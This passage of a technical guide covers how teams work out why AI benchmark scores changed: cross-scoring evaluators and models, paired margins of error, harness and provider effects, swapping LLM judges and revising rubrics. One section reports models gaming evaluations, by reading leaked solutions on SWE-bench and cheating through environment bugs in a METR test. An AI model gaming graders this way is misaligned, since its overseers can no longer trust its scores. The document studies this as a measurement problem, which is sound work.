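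The evaluator should be checked first because re-scoring stored outputs usually costs less than running agents again. Grynets and colleagues give a weaker reason, which is that an evaluator defect can look like any fault in the system, while a fault in the system can't look like an evaluator defect. The second claim is too strong, as another of their experiments shows. A model converted whole files and many outputs were far too short, which could have meant that a length limit was cutting them off. But the longest output had 7,548 tokens and the limit was 32,768, so the model was shortening the files itself.

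### The cross-scoring table

Suppose that a team replaces its model and updates its evaluator in the same month, and the headline score falls from 72% to 69%. The harness has stayed the same. The team scores both sets of outputs with both evaluators:

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 72 | 66 | −6 |
| New outputs | 74 | 69 | −5 |
| Difference | +2 | +3 | |

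The headline drop from 72% to 69% combines a change of model with a change of evaluator. The new model scores 2 points higher than the old one under the old evaluator and 3 points higher under the new one. The new evaluator gives the old model's outputs a score 6 points lower than the old evaluator does, and the new model's outputs a score 5 points lower. Changing the evaluator first (−6 + 3) or the model first (+2 − 5) gives the same 3-point fall. If the team had blamed the model and gone back to the old one while keeping the new evaluator, the score would have dropped further, to 66%.

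The model's gain is one point larger under the new evaluator. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of changing the model depends on the evaluator. It may have a harmless explanation. Suppose the true pass rate rose from 70% to 73.3%. If the old evaluator had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and the new one has 0.93 and 0.97, the identity from the first section gives all four scores in the table. Youden's J rises from 0.60 to 0.90, so the measured gain is 60% of the true gain under the old evaluator and 90% under the new one. But the new evaluator might also be rejecting an answer format that the old model used slightly more often than the new model does. The four scores can't distinguish these explanations, so someone has to read the verdicts.

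Interactions can be much larger than one point. METR, which tests frontier AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it re-estimated older models' horizons with new tasks and new infrastructure (METR, 2026). The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Combining old estimates for some models with new estimates for others would have given the wrong trend.

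### Uncertainty from paired results

The four scores come from the same tasks, so the team should compare verdicts task by task. If `after` and `before` hold a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each fail, the change in points and its 95% margin are:

```python
def change(after, before):
    d = [after[t] - before[t] for t in tasks]
    return 100 * mean(d), 196 * stdev(d) / sqrt(len(d))
```

Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 tasks. On the old outputs, the new evaluator turns 70 passes into fails and 10 fails into passes. It therefore lowers the score by 6 points, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Treating the two evaluators' scores as independent samples would give a margin of 4.0 points, because that calculation ignores their agreement on the other 920 tasks.

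The models disagree on many more tasks. Suppose that, under the new evaluator, the new model passes 140 tasks that the old one failed and fails 110 that the old one passed. Its gain is 3 points, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The team can therefore be confident that the evaluator lowered the score, but the evidence that the model improved is weaker.

To calculate the interaction, the team takes the model's change under the new evaluator for each task and subtracts its change under the old one. If the result is +1 on 42 tasks, −1 on 32 and zero on the rest, the interaction is 1.0 point with a margin of 1.7, so it could easily be chance.

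McNemar's test, a standard test for paired verdicts, also uses only the tasks on which two results differ. Grynets and colleagues used it to compare two versions of their migration setup, which exactly matched a human translation in 99 and 86 of 1,000 cases. The p-value was 0.208, so they did not claim a difference.

These margins assume one run per task. If there are several, the team should average the verdicts within each task first, because runs of the same task are not independent. Repeating an experiment also guards against reading too much into a single comparison. Grynets and colleagues report one case in which an apparent gain of 23.3 points became a loss of 9.3 when they repeated the experiment. They now report an effect only if the difference between two averages exceeds the combined spread of the repeats on both sides. In their simulation with five repeats per side, the true difference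 had to be about 5.8 standard deviations for this rule to detect it 80% of the time, so a difference that falls short of the threshold does not prove that two versions are equal.

### Harness and provider effects

If the harness has changed too, the new outputs differ from the old ones for two reasons, and the cross-scoring table can't separate them. Suppose the team reruns the old model in the current harness, grades it with the new evaluator, and gets 63%. The old model's stored outputs scored 66% with that evaluator, so the harness change lowered the score by 3 points. The new model scores 69% in the same harness, so the model improved by 6 points, twice the gain shown in the table. The full path is 72 → 66 → 63 → 69.

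Effects of this size are common on agent benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports that switching the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and the standard one that most providers support.

The choice of provider can matter even more for open-weight models, which many companies host. Epoch AI ran several such models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one of them, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others. Part of this gap arose because Epoch AI, in this experiment, counted a request that still failed after several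 retries as a wrong answer. For its published scores, Epoch AI normally makes sure that no such errors remain.

Other provider faults produce no error message. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers, or applied a lower length limit than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, the gateway that passed on the requests, so GPT-OSS 120B performed the same at all three levels of reasoning. To find such faults, a team can compare the lengths of old and new outputs and count how many stop mid-sentence. Epoch AI also found that providers served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than established ones. A model may therefore score higher a month after its release than in the first week, even though its weights are the same.

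Some differences in settings don't matter. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI states that these differences were not statistically significant, although The Decoder presents them as an effect of the configuration. With 198 questions, a single score of 77% has a margin of error of about 6 points. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores agree closely with its results. A change of harness is therefore a much more likely cause of a different score on an agent benchmark than on a multiple-choice exam.

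### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data of a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it, then 95% after a researcher fixed problems with the grading and tasks and switched to a less constrained scaffold. The new scaffold may account for part of the 53-point gain, but a reader could easily credit most of it to the grading fixes because the example appears in a passage about faulty evaluations.

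The HAL team, which runs the leaderboard for the benchmark, gives the intermediate score in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

| Scaffold | Original grading | Corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold | 42% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 78% | 95% |

Changing the scaffold added 36 points, and the corrections added about 17 more. One fault was in the grader's tolerance for small variations. The benchmark's creators had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three were identical, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, an agent answered 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991.

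The empty cell means we can't calculate exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the corrected grading, but we can calculate a range. The percentages on HAL's leaderboard are consistent with 45 tasks, of which the CORE-Agent run passed 19. The corrections affected eight tasks and removed a ninth, whose data are no longer online. The CORE-Agent run's corrected score would be 19 of 44 (43%) if none of the eight corrections helped it, and 27 of 44 (61%) if all eight did. Under the corrected grading, the scaffold therefore accounts for between 34 and 52 percentage points, which is most of the improvement in either case.

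HAL's results for other models show why one model's scaffold effect can't stand in for another's.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1 in HAL's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, but 36 points higher in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run, and 9 points is only four tasks, so the apparent regression may have been chance. The 36-point lead is too large to be chance. The HAL team doesn't know why the scaffold mattered so much for Opus 4.5, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hold back a more capable model.

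HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for the Opus 4.5 run with Claude Code. A fair comparison with the other runs uses its original score of 78%, because nobody has corrected the grading of the other runs.

The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new. The HAL team found that many of the grading errors appeared only once agents became capable. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by valid methods that the benchmark's creators had not expected. So a grader that worked well on weaker models may reject more correct work as models improve, and teams need to repeat the fifth step with each stronger model.

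### When a model exploits the grader

A new model may score higher because it has found a way to pass without doing the task. In this case the evaluator hasn't changed, but it has a defect that other models could also exploit. The team should record the defect and the model's use of it as separate findings. Repairing the evaluator corrects the score but doesn't change the model, which may take shortcuts in other tasks too.

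A cross-scoring table can reveal such a case through a large interaction. Suppose the old model scores 60% with both the old grader and a repaired one, while the new model scores 75% with the old grader and 62% with the repaired one. The repair lowers the new model's score by 13 points and leaves the old model's unchanged. The 62% may still understate the new model's ability, because it might have solved some of the remaining tasks properly if no shortcut had been available. The team can't determine this from stored outputs, so it has to run the new model again in the repaired environment.

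The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer then found that the test environment had left existing solutions accessible to the model and that the model had used them.

A faulty grader can also penalise a model for following instructions. Anthropic reports that some of METR's tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Claude models that stopped at the stated score failed, and models that ignored that score did better.

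Even when evaluators detect the exploitation, they still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts as cheating any attempt to improve the result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what happens to those attempts:

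| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could have. Discarding them assumes the remaining tasks are representative, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

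METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it relied instead on the long-term trend and further benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

A team should measure the rate of cheating as carefully as any other score. METR could count only the attempts it detected, and it believes that the prompts and task wording also affect the rate. If a new model cheats more often than its predecessor, the team should run both with the same prompts before attributing the difference to the model. It should also decide in advance how to score runs with cheating, and publish the results under the alternative scoring rules and the number of runs affected.

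### When the old judge or model is gone

The team can complete most of the investigation without the old evaluator if it kept the old outputs. In the example, the old outputs' original score of 72 is already on record, and the new evaluator gives the old outputs 66 and the new outputs 69. Changing the evaluator therefore lowered the score of the old outputs by 6 points, and the model gained 3 points under the new evaluator. The team can't measure the interaction without the 74, which is the old evaluator's score for the new outputs.

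If the old outputs are lost but the old model is still available, the team can rerun it and grade the new outputs with the current evaluator. The comparison with the new model is then sound, because both models ran in the same harness and were graded by the same evaluator. But the difference between the old model's originally reported score and its rerun score combines the effects of any changes to the evaluator and the harness.

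If the old model is gone but its outputs remain, the team can still use the cross-scoring table, and only the fourth step is impossible. In place of that step, the team can rerun a third model whose outputs it has stored, ideally an open-weight model that it hosts itself so that no provider can change it. A stable score makes a harness change less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a harness can affect models very differently, as the CORE-Bench results show.

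Human labels help when two judges disagree and nobody knows which is right. People label a random sample of each model's outputs without knowing which model produced them. The difference between the two pass rates gives an estimate of the change in the outputs that doesn't rely on either judge, although a small sample gives a wide margin of error.

If the old outputs and the old model are both gone, the team usually can't tell what caused the change in score. It should record the cause as unknown, start a new baseline with the current evaluator, and avoid presenting the old and new scores as a continuous trend.

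### Recording the finding

The record should give each cause its own entry, including the causes that the team could not test. For the example with 1,000 tasks, it might look like this:

| Cause | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing verdicts | None in either run | High |
| Evaluator | −6 points on the old outputs (margin 1.7) | High |
| Type of evaluator change | Rubric revision, since 28 of 30 changed verdicts follow the new wording | High |
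| Model | +3 points under the new evaluator (margin 3.1) | Low |
| Interaction | 1 point (margin 1.7) | Not established |
| Harness | Same version, old model not run again | Moderate |

If the investigation leads to a repair, the team should write down the effect it expects before running anything. Grynets and colleagues did this for their migration evaluator, predicting that fewer units would be blocked and more would fail, because the agent would attempt code it had never reached before. Without that note, the rise in failures would have looked like a regression. They keep a list of all such changes, including the failed ones. Of the 46 in their paper, 26 had the predicted effect, 8 partly had it, 3 failed, 1 was inconclusive and 8 had not yet had a full run.

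## Replacing the judge model

A team that plans to replace its LLM judge can measure the effect before switching, while the old judge still works. Both judges score the same stored outputs, and the team uses the differences to decide whether to convert the old scores, re-score the old outputs or reject the new judge. This is the comparison in the first row of the cross-scoring table, with repeated runs to show how much of the difference is due to chance.

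1. Freeze about 50 outputs from the task that the judge will grade. Include some that experts consider sound, some with known faults and some ordinary ones.
2. Have each judge score every output at least twice, with the same prompt and, where the provider allows it, the same settings.
3. Check whether the new scores still separate good outputs from bad ones, then whether they rank the outputs as before, and only then whether the average has moved.
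4. Decide whether to reject, re-score or convert, and test that decision on a larger random sample before switching.

These steps show whether the new judge's scores are compatible with the old ones, but not which judge is right, so the new judge also needs a check against human labels.

### Three kinds of change

Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three things that can happen to the scores. The origin of the scale can move, the order of the outputs can change, or the scale can lose resolution. Suppose an old judge gives five research proposals the scores in the second column. The remaining columns show what a new judge might give them.

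| Proposal | Old judge | Origin moves | Order changes | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

When the origin moves, every score rises by one point, so a cut-off of 6 has to become 7. When the order changes, the average can stay at 6 even though the best two proposals are now B and D instead of A and B. When the scale loses resolution, the average rises to 7, as it does when the origin moves, so a team that looked only at averages would raise the cut-off to 7 and accept all five proposals.

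Zhang and Yang derive the three kinds from a simple model of a judge. The judge assesses a proposal on several criteria, weights them, adds a constant and turns the result into a score. With two criteria,

score = g(w₁ × soundness + w₂ × novelty + b)

A change in b moves the origin, and if the function g becomes nearly flat, all proposals get about the same score. A change in the balance between w₁ and w₂ can change the order of the proposals. Suppose one proposal has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another has 5 and 8. A judge with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 prefers the first, by 6.8 to 5.9, and a judge with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 prefers the second, by 6.8 to 5.6. Nobody can observe these weights in a language model, so the formula only helps to interpret the scores.

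### Three upgrades

Zhang and Yang tested upgrades within three families of open-weight models, and fixed each model's weights so that no provider could alter a judge between runs. The judges worked on 348 research proposals, which came from machine-learning conference submissions and had ratings from human reviewers. Of these, 48 served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Zhang and Yang pre-registered each stage and made 14,882 judge calls in total, including those in later tests on hosted models and on computer code.

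| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Rank agreement (τ) | Replaced in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

The shifts are in standard deviations. Kendall's τ is the share of output pairs that the two judges order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0.2 in the example where the order changes.

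A newer judge can be more lenient than the one it replaces, as the new Qwen was on both samples. The new Gemma looked stricter on the anchors, but on the wider pool the interval for its average change included zero. That average was small because large changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest.

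Mistral's average is uninformative because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. Every answer was readable and the written justifications differed between proposals, so the software hadn't failed. When Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of defects, the new version found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, but it lost this distinction when it had to give a number. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and the same model gave usable scores on 48 pieces of code. A judge that fails the comparison may therefore work with another prompt or on another task, but the team has to repeat the comparison to find out.

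Some of the reshuffling in the top 30% is noise. When the same version of Qwen scored the pool twice, 24% of the top 30% changed for the old version and 29% for the new one. Upgrading the judge changed more of the top 30% than rerunning the same version did on average, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These figures imply total changes of about 38%, 52% and 34%. The Mistral total is far below the 59% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Ties may be responsible, because when nearly all proposals have the same score, the rule for breaking ties determines most of the top 30%.

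### Giving both judges the same facts

A new judge might score differently because it has more information than the old one. In that case, giving both the same information should bring their scores closer. Zhang and Yang had a model from another family extract a list of facts from each proposal, then gave the same list to the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma. Across 128 proposals, the gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16.

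Lists of irrelevant facts, such as a general description of reinforcement learning, narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17, so the judges seem to react more to the presence of a list in the prompt than to its content. Lists of defects based on the human reviews narrowed the gap for Qwen but hardly for Gemma. A pre-registered repeat on Mistral found no effect, although its interval was too wide to exclude a moderate one.

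The two versions can assess the same text differently. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the old and new justifications wherever the score had changed by at least a point. For Qwen, the justifications made the same points in 46% of these cases, and only the score had changed. The same was true in 19% of cases for Gemma and 16% for Mistral, and for both models the new version had usually found different defects. These percentages rely on the language model's classifications, which nobody checked by hand.

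The background facts covered about 5% of the problems that reviewers had confirmed, and the lists of defects covered 29%, so both left out most of what matters for a proposal's quality. Evidence written by experts might therefore make the judges agree more, but adding background facts to the prompt does not fix the problems caused by upgrading the judge model.

### An audit with about 200 calls

Before switching judges, a team can run Zhang and Yang's audit to check for the three kinds of change. The audit takes 192 calls if the old and new judges each score 48 anchors twice.

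```python
def audit(old, new, clean, flawed, cutoff):
    # old and new each hold two runs on the same anchors
    if modal_share(new[0]) > 0.5 or separation(new[0], clean, flawed) < 0.30:
        return "reject"
    if tau(old[0], new[0]) < min(tau(*old), tau(*new)):
        return "re-score, or keep the old judge"
    if disagreement(old[0], new[0], cutoff) > 0.10:
        return "convert"
    return "no change needed"
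```

The modal share is the share of outputs that get the most common score. Separation is the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The second test checks whether the two judges' rankings agree with each other less than repeated rankings by either judge do. The last test counts the anchors that pass the cut-off with one judge and fail with the other.

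The modal share is a more reliable sign of lost resolution than the separation. The new Mistral's separation was 0.24, so close to the threshold that random resampling of the anchors raised the flag only 51% of the time. For a judge that still works, about 24 anchors are enough if the team deliberately includes both clean and flawed ones. When eight anchors were drawn at random, the separation couldn't be calculated in 62% of draws.

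Zhang and Yang set these thresholds by convention and wrote them into a formal rule only after seeing data from the three upgrades, so those upgrades are weak evidence that the thresholds are right. Two later pairs of hosted models are better evidence because the thresholds were already fixed. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the two disagreed at the cut-off on 12.5% of them. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one, and they disagreed on 16.7%. Both pairs met the rule's criteria for conversion.

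This rule contained the tests for separation and for disagreement at the cut-off, but not the test for order. The GPT pair would have failed that test, since τ was 0.85 between versions but 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of the same version. Qwen would have failed it too, although Zhang and Yang describe its upgrade as mainly a change of origin. The test for order has no margin, so even a small loss of agreement leads to re-scoring. A team that needs only a pass mark can reasonably accept a small loss and convert the scores, but a team that uses the judge to pick the best outputs should re-score.

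The anchors can also give a wrong estimate of the size of a shift. Their estimate was too high for Gemma and too low for the GPT pair, where the wider pool gave a shift of 0.73 standard deviations and a disagreement of 33%. Converting the scores reduced that disagreement to 19%.

### Converting the scores

If only the average and the spread have changed, a straight line converts one judge's scores into the other's. Suppose that, on the same outputs, the old judge's scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new judge's have a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of 8. Then

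new score = 76 + (8 / 10) × (old score − 70)

An old cut-off of 75 becomes 76 + 0.8 × 5 = 80. Both cut-offs are half a standard deviation above their judge's mean, so 31% of outputs pass in each case if the scores follow a bell curve. If the cut-off stayed at 75, 55% of outputs would pass with the new judge, and the product would seem to have improved.

The conversion preserves the share of outputs that pass, but different outputs may pass. If the correlation between the two judges' scores is 0.6, only about 58% of the outputs above the old cut-off are also above the new one.

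The outputs used to fit the line must cover the range of scores the judge gives in practice. Zhang and Yang fitted a line for Gemma on 24 anchors that the old version had all scored between 6 and 8. Because those scores varied so little, the line had a slope of 2.5 and converted an old score of 4 to −1.7. On other proposals, it increased the average gap between versions from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. For Qwen, a line fitted on 24 anchors overcorrected, but one fitted on 40 random proposals typically removed 76% of the average gap. Random outputs are therefore better for fitting a conversion, although outputs chosen because they are good or bad are better for testing whether the judge still works.

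### Why no conversion restores a changed order

For any two outputs, a straight-line conversion with slope s gives

difference between converted scores = s × difference between old scores

If s is positive, converting the old scores keeps the outputs in the same order. In the example where the order changes, the old judge scores A at 8 and B at 7, but the new judge scores A at 6 and B at 8. No positive s can reverse their order, and a negative s would reverse every other pair too. A curve that always rises can't reverse their order either.

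The new judge has to read the proposals, because the old scores don't contain enough information to determine the new ones. A lookup table that converts 8 into 6 and 7 into 8 would reproduce the new scores of A and B. But suppose the old judge also gave a sixth proposal 7, and the new judge gives it 5. The table would have to convert 7 into both 8 and 5, since B and the sixth proposal have the same old score.

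In Zhang and Yang's data, even a line fitted on the whole pool reduced the spread of the individual gaps by only 7% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. A team that can't re-score everything can re-score some outputs and convert the rest. In a simulation on Qwen, doing this identified 83% of the new judge's top 30%, compared with 78% without conversion. The gain came from combining new scores with converted ones, because conversion alone can't change which proposals rank highest. Re-scoring 80 to 150 proposals and estimating the rest with a statistical model raised the figure to 90–94%.

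### Newer and larger judges

Re-scoring is worth doing if the new judge is more accurate, but a newer or larger model may not be. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for the problem that a score can change with the judge for several reasons. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases or make mistakes on different outputs, or the software may read its answers differently. An accuracy figure can't separate these explanations.

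Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges of four sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases. They tested each judge against the next size or release on three datasets in which a judge picks the better of two answers, making 18 tests in all. Only two differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest model to 61.7% with the next. On another dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was right 76.9% of the time and the smallest 77.9%. Accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 points between one MiniMax release and the next.

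Similar accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable. Two judges that are each right on 86% of 1,000 comparisons could disagree on as many as 280 of them if their mistakes don't overlap. Better judges still have some biases. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, and the latest MiniMax release changed 14.7%.

The software that reads judges' answers can distort a comparison between judges. In one experiment, two judges debated each verdict, and for some pairs of judges, accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first and last rounds. But when the software couldn't read a judge's first answer, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't log how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. During an upgrade, the team should count each judge's unreadable answers and compare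 the judges only on outputs where both gave a readable verdict.

### Keeping the old judge or adopting the new one

A team can pin its judge by fixing the exact model version, prompt and settings. New scores then remain comparable with old ones, and error rates measured earlier are more likely to hold. Pinning is the better choice midway through a comparison, for example when half of the models on a leaderboard already have scores. If the judge is a hosted model, the provider may still change it without notice under the same version name.

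A team that pins its judge may keep a worse one. Of the six open-weight judges that Zhang and Yang tested, the new Gemma agreed best with the human reviewers, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. It also ranked the proposals substantially differently from its predecessor, and at least part of that change was an improvement. The old Qwen was easier to mislead than its successor. When a clean proposal came with a list of defects from a different proposal, the old version took off 0.95 points and the new one 0.30. If a team uses scores to make decisions such as whether to release a model, agreement with experts matters more than continuity with last year's results.

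Providers eventually shut down old models, which forces anyone using one as a judge to replace it. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeArena* that the well-known benchmarks AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and m-Arena-Hard have used GPT-4o as a judge. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, one version of GPT-4o was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and the remaining two standard versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced the January date three months in advance, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns.

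The minimum notice before a model is retired can change too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets it at 60 days, down from six months in an earlier edition, *Model Deprecations*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026, 61 days after the announcement. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies, and has committed to preserving the weights. Its newer models reject the temperature setting, so a team that ran its judge at temperature zero can't keep that setting when it switches to one of them.

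A team that runs an open-weight judge on its own hardware won't have to replace it because a provider retires the model. An open-weight judge can also be as accurate as a hosted one. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B had a kappa of 0.17, the same as Gemini 3.1 Flash, at about half the cost. Both values are low, but the researchers reached only about 0.2 when they labelled a sample themselves. The team has to keep the weights, the prompt and the software that runs the model, because each can affect the scores.

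A team that depends on a hosted judge should prepare for the judge's retirement before the provider announces a date. It can have the judge score a few hundred varied outputs several times, then store the outputs and scores so that it can compare any later candidate with the old judge. Sunkavalli, who lost access to a judge during the essay study, advises converting scores to a common scale before combining those from different judge versions.

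A replacement from another family will probably cause more disruption than a newer version of the same model. Zhang and Yang compared twelve cross-family pairs on the same proposals and found a median τ of 0.30. Between 40% and 77% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. The provider's recommended replacement is a sensible first candidate, but OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before they switch.

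## Revising rubrics and answer keys and re-grading old results

A team may need to change its rubric or answer key after finding a wrong answer in the key, a requirement nobody meant to impose, or a kind of bad answer that passes. Leaving the fault in place keeps old and new scores comparable but wrong. If the team controls each change and re-grades its stored outputs, it can usually fix the fault and still compare models.

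### How criteria change during grading

People rarely know their full standard until they have seen some outputs. Someone grading security reports might start with the rule that a good report lists every weakness. Then a report leaves out a trivial one, and the grader has to decide whether that matters. The decision makes the standard more precise and may contradict an earlier verdict. Researchers call this criteria drift, and *Rubrics Carry the Standard* cites *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, for the observation.

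Because of criteria drift, the first and last labels in a batch can follow different standards. Once the criteria have settled, the labellers should review the early outputs again.

Revision can greatly improve a rubric. In the main experiment of *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, an LLM judge graded reports on the security of simulated cloud accounts with a checklist, and a report passed only if every check got a "yes". The first checklist, which Claude Opus wrote from descriptions of the accounts, passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Many of its checks required things that the task had not asked for, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses. Opus then revised the checklist after seeing 36 reports labeled pass or fail, which raised the share of correct reports that passed to 80.6–83.3% without letting more flawed reports through.

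Without labels, the same model, Opus, made a good hand-written checklist worse. Over four rounds of review, it added requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one series and 11.1% in another. Having Opus write test cases for its first checklist didn't help either. The judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on 71 or 72 of the 72 tests, but the checklist still failed 94% of the correct reports. Opus had written the tests to its own standard, so they couldn't show that the standard was wrong.

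### Clarifications, corrections and changes of standard

Suppose a benchmark asks an agent to tell a customer the amount of a refund. The team might revise the evaluator in three ways:

| Revision | Example | Comparing old and new scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The rubric now mentions that "$1,054" and "1054 dollars" are both acceptable, as people had always assumed | Safe if re-grading changes almost no verdicts, otherwise only after re-grading |
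| Correction | The key contained 1,045, but the right amount is 1,054 | Only after re-grading |
| Change of standard | The reply must now also explain how to appeal | Not safe, because the two scores measure different things |

Re-grading is still useful after a change of standard because it shows how the old models do under the new standard. But the new scores don't continue the old series. For example, the old standard might require only the right amount, while the new one also requires an explanation of the appeal. If 70% of replies meet the old standard and 40% meet the new one, the score falls from 70% to 40% without any change in the model, and each figure is correct under its own standard.

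To find out whether an edit only clarifies the rubric, the team can have people label the same outputs under the old and new wording. If their labels change by more than their usual disagreement, the standard has changed. The team should also release different kinds of revision separately where possible. If one release corrects 20 keys and adds a requirement, the team has to grade the outputs after each edit to find out which one changed the score.

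### Change control

The team should handle a revision much as software engineers handle a change to important code.

1. Write down the reason, the kind of revision and the verdicts that should change.
2. Test the new version on labelled outputs, both correct and wrong.
3. Get approval from a reviewer who doesn't know which model gains.
4. Give the evaluator a new version number.
5. Grade all stored outputs again.
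6. Publish the changed verdicts, with separate lists for fails that became passes and passes that became fails.

The team should report sensitivity and specificity separately, as it would when validating a judge. Opus's first checklist was useless, but because it caught 98.6% of flawed reports, its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed. Teams that build test sets by inserting errors into good outputs can easily end up with such a mix.

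The reviewer needs the task, the old and new wording, the reason for the change and a sample of affected outputs without model names, but not the scores. People can still sometimes recognise a model by its style, so it is better for the reviewer to decide what the task requires before reading the outputs.

If the harness stored the judge's answer to every check, the team can delete a check or change how the answers combine, then recalculate the verdicts without calling the judge again. In the security experiment, allowing one "no" per report raised the share of correct reports that passed Opus's first checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording had left it at 5.6%. The rule for combining answers therefore needs a version number as much as the wording does.

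A changed score can hide most of the changed verdicts. If a revision turns 30 of a model's fails into passes and 28 of its passes into fails on 1,000 tasks, the score moves by only 0.2 points. A short script can produce both lists:

```python
def changed_verdicts(runs, new_grade):
    gained, lost = defaultdict(list), defaultdict(list)
    for run in runs:
        before, after = run.verdict, new_grade(run)
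        if after and not before:
            gained[run.model].append(run.id)
        elif before and not after:
            lost[run.model].append(run.id)
    return gained, lost
```

With an LLM judge, the team should also repeat the grading with the old rubric, to see how many verdicts change by chance.

### Four gates for a checklist edit

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* compares four acceptance gates, which are rules for deciding whether to accept an edit to a checklist. Two of the gates depend on how much each check contributes, with responsibility split equally among checks that fail the same report. For example, when three checks fail a report, each gets a third of the credit if the report is flawed or a third of the blame if it is correct.

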